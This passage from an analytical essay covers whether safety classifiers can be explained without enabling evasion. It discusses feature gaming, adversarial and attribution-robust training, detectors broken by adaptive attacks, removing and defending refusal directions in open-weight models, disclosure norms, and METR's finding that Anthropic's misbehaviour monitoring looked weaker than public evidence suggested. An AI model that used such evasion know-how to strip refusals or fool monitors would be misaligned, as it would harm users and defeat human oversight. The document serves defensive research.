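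This is a strong argument against assuming that secrecy always improves accuracy, but it only partly applies to safety classifiers. The model assumes that raising a score is equally hard for everyone, while professional fraudsters may be willing or able to do much more than honest people to get past a check. In the last row of the table, fraudsters can add three points instead of two. No threshold then separates the two groups, because the fraudster with a score of 4 gets in, and raising the threshold to 8 would keep out the honest seller with a score of 5. The model also assumes that honest people read the rule and do what it takes to comply. Someone applying to sell on a marketplace might do that, but people do not expect to study a spam filter before sending an email.

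#### A sign that is cheap to change

A filter for fraudulent emails might react to the phrase "your account will be suspended", which appears in many frauds but also in genuine warnings from banks. By Cofone and Strandburg's questions, disclosing this would clearly enable gaming, because the phrase is only loosely tied to fraud, anyone can reword it in seconds, and the reworded fraud gets through.

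The usual remedy in strategic classification, a stricter threshold, doesn't help here because it works only if meeting the threshold takes effort. If everyone knows the rule and can reword their messages effortlessly, the phrase no longer distinguishes fraud from other messages, and the operator may as well ignore it. A secret phrase still catches fraudsters who don't test their messages, and there may be many of them if Apruzzese and colleagues are right that most real attackers use simple tactics.

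So the case for secrecy is strongest here, but the secret may not last. A fraudster can find the phrase by sending test messages and checking the verdicts, and can then tell others. Secrecy also harms honest senders most in this kind of case, since the bank could have fixed its message by changing five words. Bambauer and Zarsky's sequence of moves is a realistic description of what happens next. The operator drops a phrase once fraudsters avoid it, looks for another, and catches a new set of innocent messages.

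#### A feature that is the harm

Now suppose the filter blocks emails because they ask the recipient for a password. Giving that reason carries little risk, as with the file in the first section that was blocked for the damage it does. An honest company that asks customers for passwords by email learns to stop, as the operator wants. In Cofone and Strandburg's terms, the sign is closely tied to the harm, and changing it leads to a correct decision.

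A classifier seldom observes harm directly. It may identify a request for a password from certain words or the layout of a form, which a fraudster can change while still asking for the password. It is safe to tell the user "this message asks for a password", but it may not be safe to say "this message contains these four words", even though both explain the same block. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by explaining the harm it believes it has found and leaving out the signs the classifier used to identify it. Article 17 of the DSA similarly requires the operator to explain why the content breaks a rule.

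This approach works well when the classifier is right, but when it is wrong, the honest sender gets a false reason. The bank is told that its message asks for a password when it doesn't. The bank can see the mistake at once and complain, but it can't tell which words to change. It has to wait for a person to review the message, which may take a long time on a service that receives millions of complaints.

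## Can a classifier be trained so that explaining it is safe?

Training can make a classifier harder to fool, even for someone who knows how it works, but it has not yet made full explanations safe. The best results come from image classifiers, which still misclassify nearly half of the test images under a strong attack. Some security classifiers appear to do much better, but mostly in tests where the attacker ignored the defence.

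One demanding test is to give the attacker the model's weights, along with any explanation the operator might publish. If the classifier's verdicts stay correct, publishing those explanations adds no danger, at least for the kinds of input changes the test allowed.

### Stable explanations and robust verdicts

Explanation-robust training can have either of two aims. One is to keep the explanation the same when someone changes the input slightly, so that people can rely on it. The other, which is the only one that prevents evasion, is to keep the verdict correct when an attacker uses the explanation to change the input.

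The example filter from the first section has perfectly stable explanations, but a small change to an input can flip its verdict. Its gradient is 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and −1.5 for C on every input. Someone who reads the gradient can get a blocked input with A and B through by adding C. Stability even helps this person, because the explanation of the original input is still correct after they edit it.

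The survey by Baniecki and Biecek covers about twenty works on defending explanations against manipulation. One defence averages the results of several explanation methods, because an attacker usually targets only one. This protects an auditor from a falsified explanation but doesn't stop someone from evading the classifier. In another case, training for stable explanations also made the classifier's verdicts more robust. Findings like this led many researchers to assume that stable explanations and robust verdicts occur together.

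In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They trained seven versions of a network, with increasing weight on resisting attacks meant to change its verdict, and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 34.9%. They then altered images so that the explanations for them would resemble those for other images. After this attack, the most resistant network's explanations were further from the target explanations than the ordinary network's were, but they had also started further away. By the researchers' measure, the attack closed about 40% of the gap for the ordinary network and 38% for the most resistant one.

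They also designed a training method that acted directly on the explanations. It made the explanations easier to manipulate but didn't change accuracy under attack, so a developer can't infer one kind of robustness by measuring the other.

### Training on attacks

The most direct way to make verdicts robust is adversarial training, which has this objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(x', y; \theta)\Big]$$

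Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $N(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that the developer considers. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part finds the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training data.

In ordinary adversarial training, developers usually follow the classifier's gradient to find the change to each training example that most misleads it. The gradient is also the simplest kind of explanation, so this training already prepares the classifier for attackers who see its gradients. Developers can prepare it for attackers who see other kinds of explanation by using those explanations to choose the changes. Redwood Research did something similar when it retrained its injury filter partly on passages that people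 had written with the help of highlights showing which words most affected the filter.

The example filter shows why this can reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose the developer adds C to many harmful inputs and trains the filter to block them. C then no longer indicates that an input is harmless, so its weight moves towards zero. Before the change, a harmless input with A and C scored 0.5 and passed. If C's weight reaches zero, the same input scores 2.0, above the threshold of 1.5, so the filter blocks it.

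In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) measured how adversarial training changed accuracy on four image datasets. The training lowered ordinary accuracy by between 0.8 and 5.1 percentage points, but raised accuracy under attack from between 0% and 21% to between 42% and 92%.

These figures apply only to the changes in $N(x)$. For images, researchers usually define $N(x)$ by limiting how much each pixel can change, which makes it easy to specify and search. For a safety classifier, $N(x)$ would need to contain every rewording of a fraudulent message that is still fraudulent, or every working version of a malicious program. Nobody can list all of these, so developers train on the kinds of change they can think of, and an attacker may find one they missed.

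### Penalising large gradients

Developers can also train a model to react less to small changes, without generating any attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a 1992 method that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y; \theta)\big\|_2^2$$

The second term is the squared length of the gradient, which is large if a small change to the input would change the loss a lot. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to ordinary accuracy. If the penalty works, a published gradient still shows an attacker which direction to change the input, but each step changes the loss less.

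Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the method on three collections of small images of digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted images altered to fool other networks, and when the changes were large, they often did so better than adversarially trained networks. But the researchers acknowledged that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", which use the network's own gradients. An operator who plans to publish gradients needs a network that resists these attacks. Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection on one of the collections.

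They also found that when an attack did change a penalised network's classification, the altered digit often looked to people like the network's new answer. By Freiesleben's test, such an image is closer to a genuine counterfactual than to an adversarial example. A safety classifier with this property would be much safer to explain, because a sender who followed the explanation would tend to end up with something harmless. The evidence is slight, though, because it comes from simple images and an 11-person pilot study.

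Later work got much better results from the same idea. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports tests of a modern network on ImageNet photographs with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which use the model's own gradients. With a gradient penalty, the network classified 51.6% of images correctly under attack, compared with 56.1% for the best adversarially trained network. Training with the penalty took 60% of the computing power of adversarial training and gave slightly better accuracy on unaltered images. But the network still misclassified nearly half the images under attack, even though the attacker could change each pixel by less than 2% of its range.

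### Training for stable attributions

Chen, Wu and colleagues designed a third kind of training to keep Integrated Gradients explanations stable. Here the method compares the input $x$ with an altered version $x'$ instead of a neutral baseline, and divides the change in the loss among the features:

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\big\|_1$$

$\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ is the list of attributions for that change, and the double bars denote the sum of their absolute values. Training searches for the altered version with the largest total, then adjusts the weights to reduce that total.

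Ignoring the signs is important because positive and negative attributions would otherwise cancel out. Suppose a change to an input gives one feature an attribution of +3 and another −3. The attributions sum to zero, so the loss stays the same, but the explanation has changed considerably. The training objective adds the sizes of the attributions, for a total of 6. Chen, Wu and colleagues proved that using the plain sum instead, with $\lambda$ set to 1, turns their objective into adversarial training, which would ignore this change. A very rough approximation of Integrated Gradients turns their objective into the gradient penalty.

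In theory, their objective should also protect verdicts, because the loss can't change by more than the total size of the attributions. For some one-layer networks, it is identical to adversarial training. This is consistent with the example filter, whose gradient never changes, because the objective measures how much the altered features affect the loss, and a constant gradient can still be large.

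In practice, the protection was weaker. The table shows results on a collection of flower photographs. The last column gives the share of the 1,000 most important features that stayed in the top 1,000 when someone attacked the explanation.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top features unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
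| Stable attributions | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| Stable attributions plus adversarial | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% |

Training for stable attributions produced more stable explanations than adversarial training, but much less robust verdicts. The combined method did best on both measures on this collection. However, all the accuracy figures match whole numbers out of 136 images, which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the combined method's lead over adversarial training was only seven images. On the other three collections, both new methods produced more stable explanations than adversarial training but less robust verdicts.

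This is probably because the training did not get far enough. When training stopped for one network that recognized handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the attribution total was still between 10 and 20, which is too loose a limit to guarantee much about the verdict.

### Detecting attacks from unusual attributions

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector for altered inputs. The detector examines each input's attributions, since an altered input may look ordinary but change the verdict for unusual reasons that would show up there.

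Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-based Attribution Fingerprinting*, tried this on a classifier that looks for malicious traffic in a network of connected devices, such as sensors and smart appliances. They computed SHAP values for unaltered malicious traffic and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the error is too large:

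$$\|z - \hat{z}\|_2^2 > \tau$$

Here $z$ is the list of SHAP values for a piece of traffic, $\hat{z}$ is the reconstruction, and $\tau$ is a threshold that about 1% of unaltered traffic should exceed.

The researchers used each of three standard attacks to produce 10,000 altered records. The detector missed 52, 0 and 96 of them, so the highest attack success rate was 0.96%. It raised false alarms on 45 of 10,000 unaltered records. A rival detector missed up to 3,351 altered records, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes the rival in one place as trained on altered records and in another as trained only on unaltered ones.

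Two of the three attacks also have identical average SHAP values for each of the 39 features, to every digit shown. Different attacks are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, which suggests an error in at least that part of the analysis.

The larger problem is that all three attacks were designed only to fool the traffic classifier, and none was designed to avoid unusual attributions. The attacker knew everything about that classifier, but Sharma and colleagues report no adaptive attack, in which the attacker also knows about the detector and adjusts to it. The attacks also changed lists of measurements, not actual network traffic.

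Attackers may be able to mislead a classifier without producing unusual attributions. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks misled an image classifier and manipulated its explanation at the same time. Stable explanations could therefore help the defender by making it harder to hide an attack on the classifier's verdict.

#### An earlier defence that failed

A similar defence, Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), was designed for face recognition. In 2018, a leading conference ranked it among the top 3% of submissions. Its developers found the neurons linked to features such as eyes, noses and mouths, and made a second version of the network in which those neurons counted for more. They rejected any image on which the two versions disagreed, and reported catching at least 90% of images altered by one strong attack.

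*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini attacked the original network as if AmI did not exist, and tried again whenever AmI rejected the result. This worked on every image, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than its 9.9% false alarm rate.

If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts means that roughly 3% of single attempts got through. In a test that allowed only one attempt per image, AmI would have appeared to catch about 97%. The result from Sharma and colleagues is also a single-attempt rate, since it counts how many altered records got through, not whether a persistent attacker eventually would. A low rate per attempt is still useful if the operator can block someone after the first alarm.

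Carlini expected an adaptive attack on AmI to need far fewer attempts, and warned developers not to rely on tests in which the attacker ignores the defence. He also urged them to find out why an attack failed before concluding that their defence had stopped it.

Ma and Ye (2025) retested AmI in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* and found another weakness. With its default settings, AmI caught between 19% and 66% of the altered images in six tests. They could reproduce the developers' figures of 85% to 98% only by adjusting one setting separately for most of the attacks, which an operator can't do without knowing which attack is coming.

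With a more extreme value of the same setting, the detector caught three altered images that AmI had missed, which Ma and Ye report as a detection rate of 100%. But it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that had not fooled the network, so a high detection rate is to be expected. The results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network.

### Repairing a classifier from the inside

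Developers can also use interpretability research to find and repair weak parts of a classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, did this with filters for toxic text. Most of the filters were based on BERT and RoBERTa, language models that each have 144 attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. The researchers altered texts until a filter misclassified them, then switched off one head at a time to see whether the filter classified them correctly again.

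For a RoBERTa filter trained on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, switching off one attention head raised accuracy on the altered comments by 70.4 percentage points. Accuracy started near zero because the researchers had kept only comments that fooled the filter. For Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 1,024 heads, switching off the most effective single head recovered 37.3 points on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

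However, the 70.4 points are poor evidence of protection against evasion. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments the researchers tried to alter were toxic, but 2,415 altered comments fooled the filter. At least 1,832 of those, or 76%, must have been harmless comments that the filter now flagged as toxic, whereas an evader wants toxic comments to pass as harmless. A filter that passed every comment would have correctly classified at least 76% of these 2,415 comments, which is more than the repaired filter achieved.

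The researchers' other results suggest that the repair did make the filter pass more comments. They concluded that the head mostly detects toxicity. Switching off this head and one other lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by 1.7 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. In their abstract, they report a loss of at most 0.6 points, but that figure comes from a test in which nearly all the comments were harmless. On a balanced test, switching off the one head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. They did not measure the loss of accuracy for Llama Guard 2.

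ToxiGen is a better test of protection against evasion, because about 45% of the altered texts for RoBERTa were toxic. The table compares the repair with two kinds of retraining. Adversarial training here makes small changes to the numbers that represent each word, and data augmentation adds altered texts to the training data.

| RoBERTa on ToxiGen | Accuracy on ordinary texts | Accuracy on altered texts |
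|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2% | 0% |
| Two heads switched off | 85.5% | 29.8% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 38.7% |
| Data augmentation | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Data augmentation recovered about twice as much as switching off heads, without reducing ordinary accuracy. On Jigsaw, however, it lowered RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy by 10.9 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the Jigsaw filters' heavy dependence on one head, whereas the ToxiGen filters spread the task over many.

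The tests of the repaired filters used texts altered to fool the original ones. An attacker who can get explanations of a repaired filter would look for its new weak points, and these results don't show how many it has.

### Protecting refusal in open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models face the strongest version of this problem, because anyone can download the weights and researchers have already published how refusal works. These developers want a model to keep refusing harmful requests even when someone tries to suppress its refusal direction.

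LAT and ReFAT are forms of adversarial training that disturb the model's internal activity instead of its input, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests despite the disturbance. Circuit Breakers and RepBend train the model to change the internal activity that accompanies harmful answers. All four methods require further training for every new model.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a faster alternative, DDO, which leaves the refusal mechanism in place and adds a strong decoy signal to the model. Common methods of finding the refusal direction then find the decoy instead, and suppressing the decoy leaves most of the model's refusals intact. One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the trained defences.

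The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Without a defence, it answered 85.1% of harmful requests after standard suppression of the refusal direction and 88.7% after an attack with an automated editing tool. The table shows the same rates with four of the defences in place. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered in a separate test without an attack. The undefended model answered 94.8% of these.

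| Defence | Standard suppression | Automated tool | Adaptive attack, worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

Every defence worked well against standard suppression, and DDO also kept the rate below 10% on five other families of models. Some defences made the model less useful to ordinary users. ReFAT made it refuse about four in ten harmless requests, and LAT about eight in ten. DDO had smaller side effects. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, and its conversation rating fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10. An additional repair step raised the share of harmless requests the model answered to 99.2%.

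Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues tried adaptive attacks, and these were much more successful. Whichever of the four defences was used, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests in the worst case. The 65% and 1.8% figures for DDO come from different versions. Muhamed and colleagues found that spreading the decoy signal over more directions helps against stronger attacks but weakens protection against the simplest one, so a developer can't expect a single version to achieve the best figure in every column.

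The attacks did damage the model, which gives some protection. After the longest adaptive attack, the conversation rating was 5.82 with DDO and 4.01 with ReFAT, either of which might be too low for someone who wants a capable model without refusals.

Muhamed and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning, the other easy way to remove refusals, and they assumed that the attacker could not get the original model, without the defence. DDO is therefore more useful for new models than for those that people can already download without it. The researchers describe it as a way to make refusals harder to remove, and do not claim that it guarantees safety.

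## Should findings about how safeguards work be published?

Researchers should usually publish general findings about how safeguards work, but they have less reason to release code that applies a finding, especially if it works against models people have already downloaded. Computer security has two long-standing norms for such decisions, one about secrecy and one about reporting flaws. Neither fits AI safeguards well, and researchers who study refusal have mostly set their own rules, often in a paragraph at the end of a paper.

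Publishing findings about how safeguards work could help people defeat them. In 2023, AI safety researchers debated a different risk, that publishing interpretability research would help companies build more capable AI sooner. A finding can pose one risk without the other. For example, showing how a model refuses requests does little to make models more capable, but it can help people remove refusals.

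### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy has a full description of it. Only the key, a short secret that users can easily change, should need protection. Modern encryption follows this principle, and its standard methods are public. Someone without the key who guessed a trillion times a second would need about ten billion billion years to try all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys.

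A learned classifier's weights may be secret, but they don't protect it the way a cryptographic key protects an encrypted message. A wrong guess at a key rules out only that guess, whereas a failed attempt to evade a classifier often shows the attacker what to change, especially if the classifier displays its scores.

A new cryptographic key makes everything the enemy knew about the old one useless, but a classifier retrained on similar data will probably share many of the old one's weaknesses. Similarly, some altered malware got past detectors that the malware's makers had never tested it on.

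The private policy an operator writes for a public guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard is the closest thing to a cryptographic key, because it is easy to replace. But the policy has to resemble the rules the operator gives its users, so an attacker can guess much of it from those rules.

The principle is more useful as a standard for testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, advises developers to test their systems before deployment against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work. Carlini gave similar advice after breaking AmI, the face-recognition defence. If a safeguard passes such a test, publishing how it works adds little risk.

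Current safeguards tend to fail Kerckhoffs's standard, which is that a system should stay secure even after its design is disclosed. With any of the four refusal defences compared in the previous section, the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests under the worst adaptive attack. But the standard doesn't settle whether to publish the details of a weak design that people still rely on. Kerckhoffs did not argue that disclosing a system makes it secure, and if a safeguard would not survive disclosure, secrecy may be a large part of the protection it offers.

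### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and waits before publishing, so that the maker can write a fix and users can install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. The deadline pressures makers who might otherwise ignore the report. When the process works, most users have the fix before attackers read about the flaw.

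This suits a company that runs its own spam filter or guard model, because it can retrain the classifier and give every user the new version at once. But retraining a classifier against one trick may leave similar tricks working, whereas a programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting the faulty line of code. After three rounds of retraining, contractors needed about twice as long to fool Redwood's injury filter, but they still succeeded.

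The process fails for open-weight models. A developer can release a better version but can't recall or change the copies on other people's computers. Users of ordinary software want the update because they could be harmed by the flaw, but someone running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who will keep the old version.

| | Encryption program | Classifier that its operator runs | Open-weight model |
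|---|---|---|---|
| Secret that is cheap to replace | The key | At most a private policy or threshold | None |
| What the maker can repair | Usually the whole flaw | Often only part of it | Only future releases |
| Who decides whether to install the repair | A user who wants it | The operator | Anyone with a copy, including attackers |

Researchers may also not know whom to tell. The 2024 work on refusal found the same weakness in 13 models. To warn every developer whose models might share it, the researchers would have had to contact many organisations, and each additional one would have made a leak more likely.

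Advance warning can still protect models that developers have not yet released. The decoy defence in the previous section, for example, helps only if attackers can't get the original, undefended model. A developer who learns of a flaw before release can add a defence or keep the weights private, but neither is possible once the weights are out. For open-weight models, the value of delaying publication therefore depends on release dates, which outside researchers rarely know.

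### The case for openness

Supporters of publication usually point out first that defenders can't fix a weakness they don't know about. The discovery of the refusal direction made refusals easy to remove, but it also gave Muhamed and colleagues the idea for their decoy. Han and Takahashi (2026) used related methods in *Safety Direction Adapter* to restore refusals in models that had lost some of them through further training.

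The best objection to publishing is that defenders could get the same knowledge privately. If the flaw is in one company's guard model, only that company can repair it, so a private report is enough. The objection is weaker when many open-weight models share the flaw, because the person who found it doesn't know most of the people who might develop a defence. They work at universities, companies and government institutes around the world.

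A second argument is that attackers would find the weakness anyway. Suppose another group would publish the same discovery $m$ months later. Publishing now gives attackers $m$ extra months to use it, but it gives defenders the same head start. If the knowledge is worth $A$ a month to attackers and $D$ a month to defenders, measured on the same scale, the net benefit of publishing now is:

$$m\,(D - A)$$

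If someone else is about to publish the same finding, $m$ is small and the decision to publish hardly matters. But $m$ doesn't affect whether publishing helps or harms overall. That depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers, which the two sides dispute.

The argument for publishing is much stronger if attackers already have the knowledge and are keeping it to themselves, because withholding it then protects nobody and leaves defenders ignorant. Even so, a few experts knowing a technique is different from thousands of hobbyists having it, as Nanda acknowledged after abliteration spread.

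Publication also exposes safeguards that don't work. Carlini could break AmI because its developers had published it. An operator that relied on an unpublished version might have kept trusting it.

Critics can answer that a few trusted testers could have found the same problem without telling the public. That might work if the testers are good and the operator listens to them. But AmI had already impressed the expert reviewers at a leading conference, and the person who broke it could read the paper and decide for himself that it was worth attacking.

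### The case for restraint

The main argument for restraint is that publishing how a safeguard works lowers the cost and skill needed to defeat it. But the cost may already be low. Fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply when Arditi and colleagues published their method, so the method can't have saved an attacker much money.

Even when fine-tuning a model is affordable, the effort may be enough to stop someone with a passing interest. Researchers should therefore judge how much a new finding would help by comparing it with the easiest existing method for the least skilled people likely to try. A comparison based on experts will usually make publication look safer than it is.

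Tools also spread quickly, as abliteration software and the models edited with it did. Researchers could publish a finding and withhold the tool, but that would delay the spread only until someone else built a tool from the finding. Nobody knows how long that would have taken for abliteration, because the original post included a working demonstration.

The most serious argument against publishing concerns flaws that nobody can fix. A researcher who is unsure whether to publish such a finding has a reason to wait, because they can still publish it later but can't take it back once it is out.

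With open-weight models, however, waiting can also do permanent damage. While researchers keep quiet about a flaw, developers may release more models that have it, and they can't recall those either. A researcher could prevent some of this damage by warning developers privately. But regulators and customers, unaware of the flaw, couldn't press a developer who released a vulnerable model anyway.

### What researchers say about their own work

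Several 2026 papers on how models refuse include a statement about misuse. Their authors had to weigh the same considerations, but they settled on different rules, and some gave much more reasoning than others.

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), of the AI company Nous Research, briefly defend publishing their findings in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*. Their paper identifies small parts of a model that contribute to refusal. They acknowledge that this could help people attack safety mechanisms, but believe that the work's scientific value outweighs the risk. They add that other researchers are making similar findings, and hope that a better understanding of fragile safeguards will lead to stronger ones. They plan to release their code openly.

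The paper may reach the right conclusion, but it doesn't estimate the benefit or the risk of publishing. Its remark about similar findings doesn't help much either, because if others are about to publish the same thing, the paper adds less to both the risk and the scientific benefit.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, reason much more carefully. They first point out that their method requires access to a model's internals, which someone who can only send prompts doesn't have. They then concede that this doesn't stop people who download open-weight models to strip out refusals and share the results. Those people already have effective methods for common kinds of model, so Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that their paper mainly adds to the risk for less common designs.

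This is the right comparison because it measures the paper's effect against what attackers can already do. They decided to publish anyway, arguing that their main contribution is a working defence for those same designs and that they couldn't explain it without revealing how they found it. But by their own account, the defence performs no better than a simple rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector raises an alarm. The benefit to defenders is therefore smaller than the ethics statement implies, although defenders may still gain from the underlying science.

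Bosco and Srinivasan also disclosed that a well-known jailbreak completely bypasses their detector on one model. They argue that defenders are better off knowing this than relying on a defence whose failures are hidden. Disclosure was easy to justify in this case because the jailbreak was already public and the detector was a research prototype. It would be much harder to justify if the detector protected millions of people and the operator had not yet repaired it.

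*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) presents a tool, built over a weekend, for checking whether a model's internal activity matches its refusals on hazardous biology. DeLeeuw published the weaknesses that anyone could observe by ordinary testing, but recommends that users who discover a new mechanism for disabling refusals with the tool tell the model's developer before publishing.

Researchers could apply this rule without guessing how large the benefits and harms are. But all five models in the study have public weights, so even a quick warning to the developer would only help it protect later versions. The rule also treats behaviour as safe to publish because people can observe it, but a published list of weaknesses still saves attackers the work of finding them.

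DeLeeuw also used legal protections. The 22 most hazardous of the 75 test prompts are available only to people who sign an agreement, and the licence for the code forbids harmful uses. A licence gives grounds to sue a company or university laboratory that breaks it, but it is unlikely to deter an anonymous person who already intends to commit a crime.

Han and Takahashi, who work at a Japanese government research institute, chose staged disclosure. They recognise that the files they use to strengthen refusals could also help someone weaken them, so they plan to review the risk of misuse before releasing those files. They intend to make the code public once a conference or journal accepts the paper.

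That plan protects the files better than the method. The models that the files come from are public. If the released code includes the step that creates the files, anyone able to run it could make their own, and the review would only slow down people who can't. Han and Takahashi don't claim more than this, and they accept that no one can make such edits to open-weight models "cryptographically impossible".

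| Paper | What the researchers restrict | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Herring and colleagues | No restriction mentioned | Open release planned |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Jailbreak materials and harmful answers | Public release planned |
| DeLeeuw | The most hazardous test prompts | Public, with a restrictive licence |
| Han and Takahashi | Files that alter refusal | Open release planned |

Barez and colleagues advise researchers in general to weigh the harm of publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour and to withhold them where necessary. They think researchers who discover how a deployed model fails should work with its developer to fix the problem before publishing the details. But they reject the argument that interpretability research itself should be restricted because it is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders.

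These positions are compatible, because the first two concern particular details and the last concerns a whole field. Barez and colleagues don't give a threshold for withholding a result, so Herring and colleagues could accept this advice and still publish, while a more cautious team could accept it and withhold the same result.

Barez and colleagues also raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI models might learn from published interpretability methods and organise their internal activity in ways that resist inspection. The other four papers do not mention this in their statements. Licences and signed agreements would do little to prevent it once a paper was in a model's training data.

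### A finding, a set of files or a working program

Much of the disagreement is easier to resolve if researchers decide separately whether to publish the general finding, the exact files and the code. All four teams in the table published their findings and three restricted some files or data, but none plans to keep its code private. In refusal research, releasing code may call for more caution.

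A general finding, such as "refusal depends strongly on one direction", is most useful to people who already know how to study models. They include nearly everyone who might build a defence, as well as skilled attackers. A hobbyist would learn little from it. Regulators and developers also need such findings to decide whether safety training is enough to justify releasing a model's weights.

Exact files, such as the measured direction for one model, save an expert some work. In a ready-to-use form, they could also help someone with less skill, but usually only with that model or closely related ones. They become less useful as people switch to newer models. Similarly, a list of prompts that a particular filter misses loses much of its value once the operator retrains the filter.

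Publishing working code lowers the skill needed to evade safeguards more than publishing other details does. The code may also work on models released later, as abliteration software has, so the risk can grow with every new release. Withholding the code does not stop experts, who can write their own, but they are a small share of the people who might want it.

Withholding code harms science because it makes results harder for other researchers to check. For instance, someone with the code from the 2020 malware study by Rosenberg and colleagues could probably find out why its random control did so badly. A defence that nobody else can test is also more likely to prove ineffective, as AmI did.

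Researchers can reduce this drawback by giving the code to reviewers and other research groups first and releasing it publicly later, if at all. OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. But someone has to decide who gets early access, and that tends to favour well-known institutions, so an independent researcher like DeLeeuw might be left out.

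The best choice also depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. If an operator can repair its classifier, researchers can wait for the repair and then publish everything, including the code. If the flaw is in open-weight models, the code will keep working on the copies already released. Researchers would then need a better reason to publish it than an expired deadline, such as a defence that others can't test without the code.

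### Letting outsiders see what the public can't

Companies face a similar decision about their own safeguards. They can publish a report with some details removed and let an independent reviewer read the full version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several reports by the AI developer Anthropic in this way.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour, meaning pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The reviewers, who worked for METR, read Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring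 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This monitoring checks Anthropic's own models for misbehaviour rather than screening the public's messages, but the dilemma is much the same. Examples of what a monitor misses are some of the best evidence that it is weak, but they could also help a person or a model evade it. In this case, the reviewers could tell the public about the weakness without publishing the examples. Anyone who had read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

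The arrangement works only if the reviewers are free to report what they found. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that the process did not change any of their conclusions, though they made minor edits in response to its comments. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have learned that the company's monitoring looked weaker to reviewers with inside access.

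A few weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better terms. Anthropic could redact information that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was removed. Readers can therefore tell how much of the argument rests on evidence they can't see.

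METR had been moving towards this for about a year. For a pilot review, METR (2025) read Anthropic's report with and without redactions and commented on the company's choices about what to redact. METR (2026) then reviewed a later report on the risk of sabotage by one model, with access to five passages missing from the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

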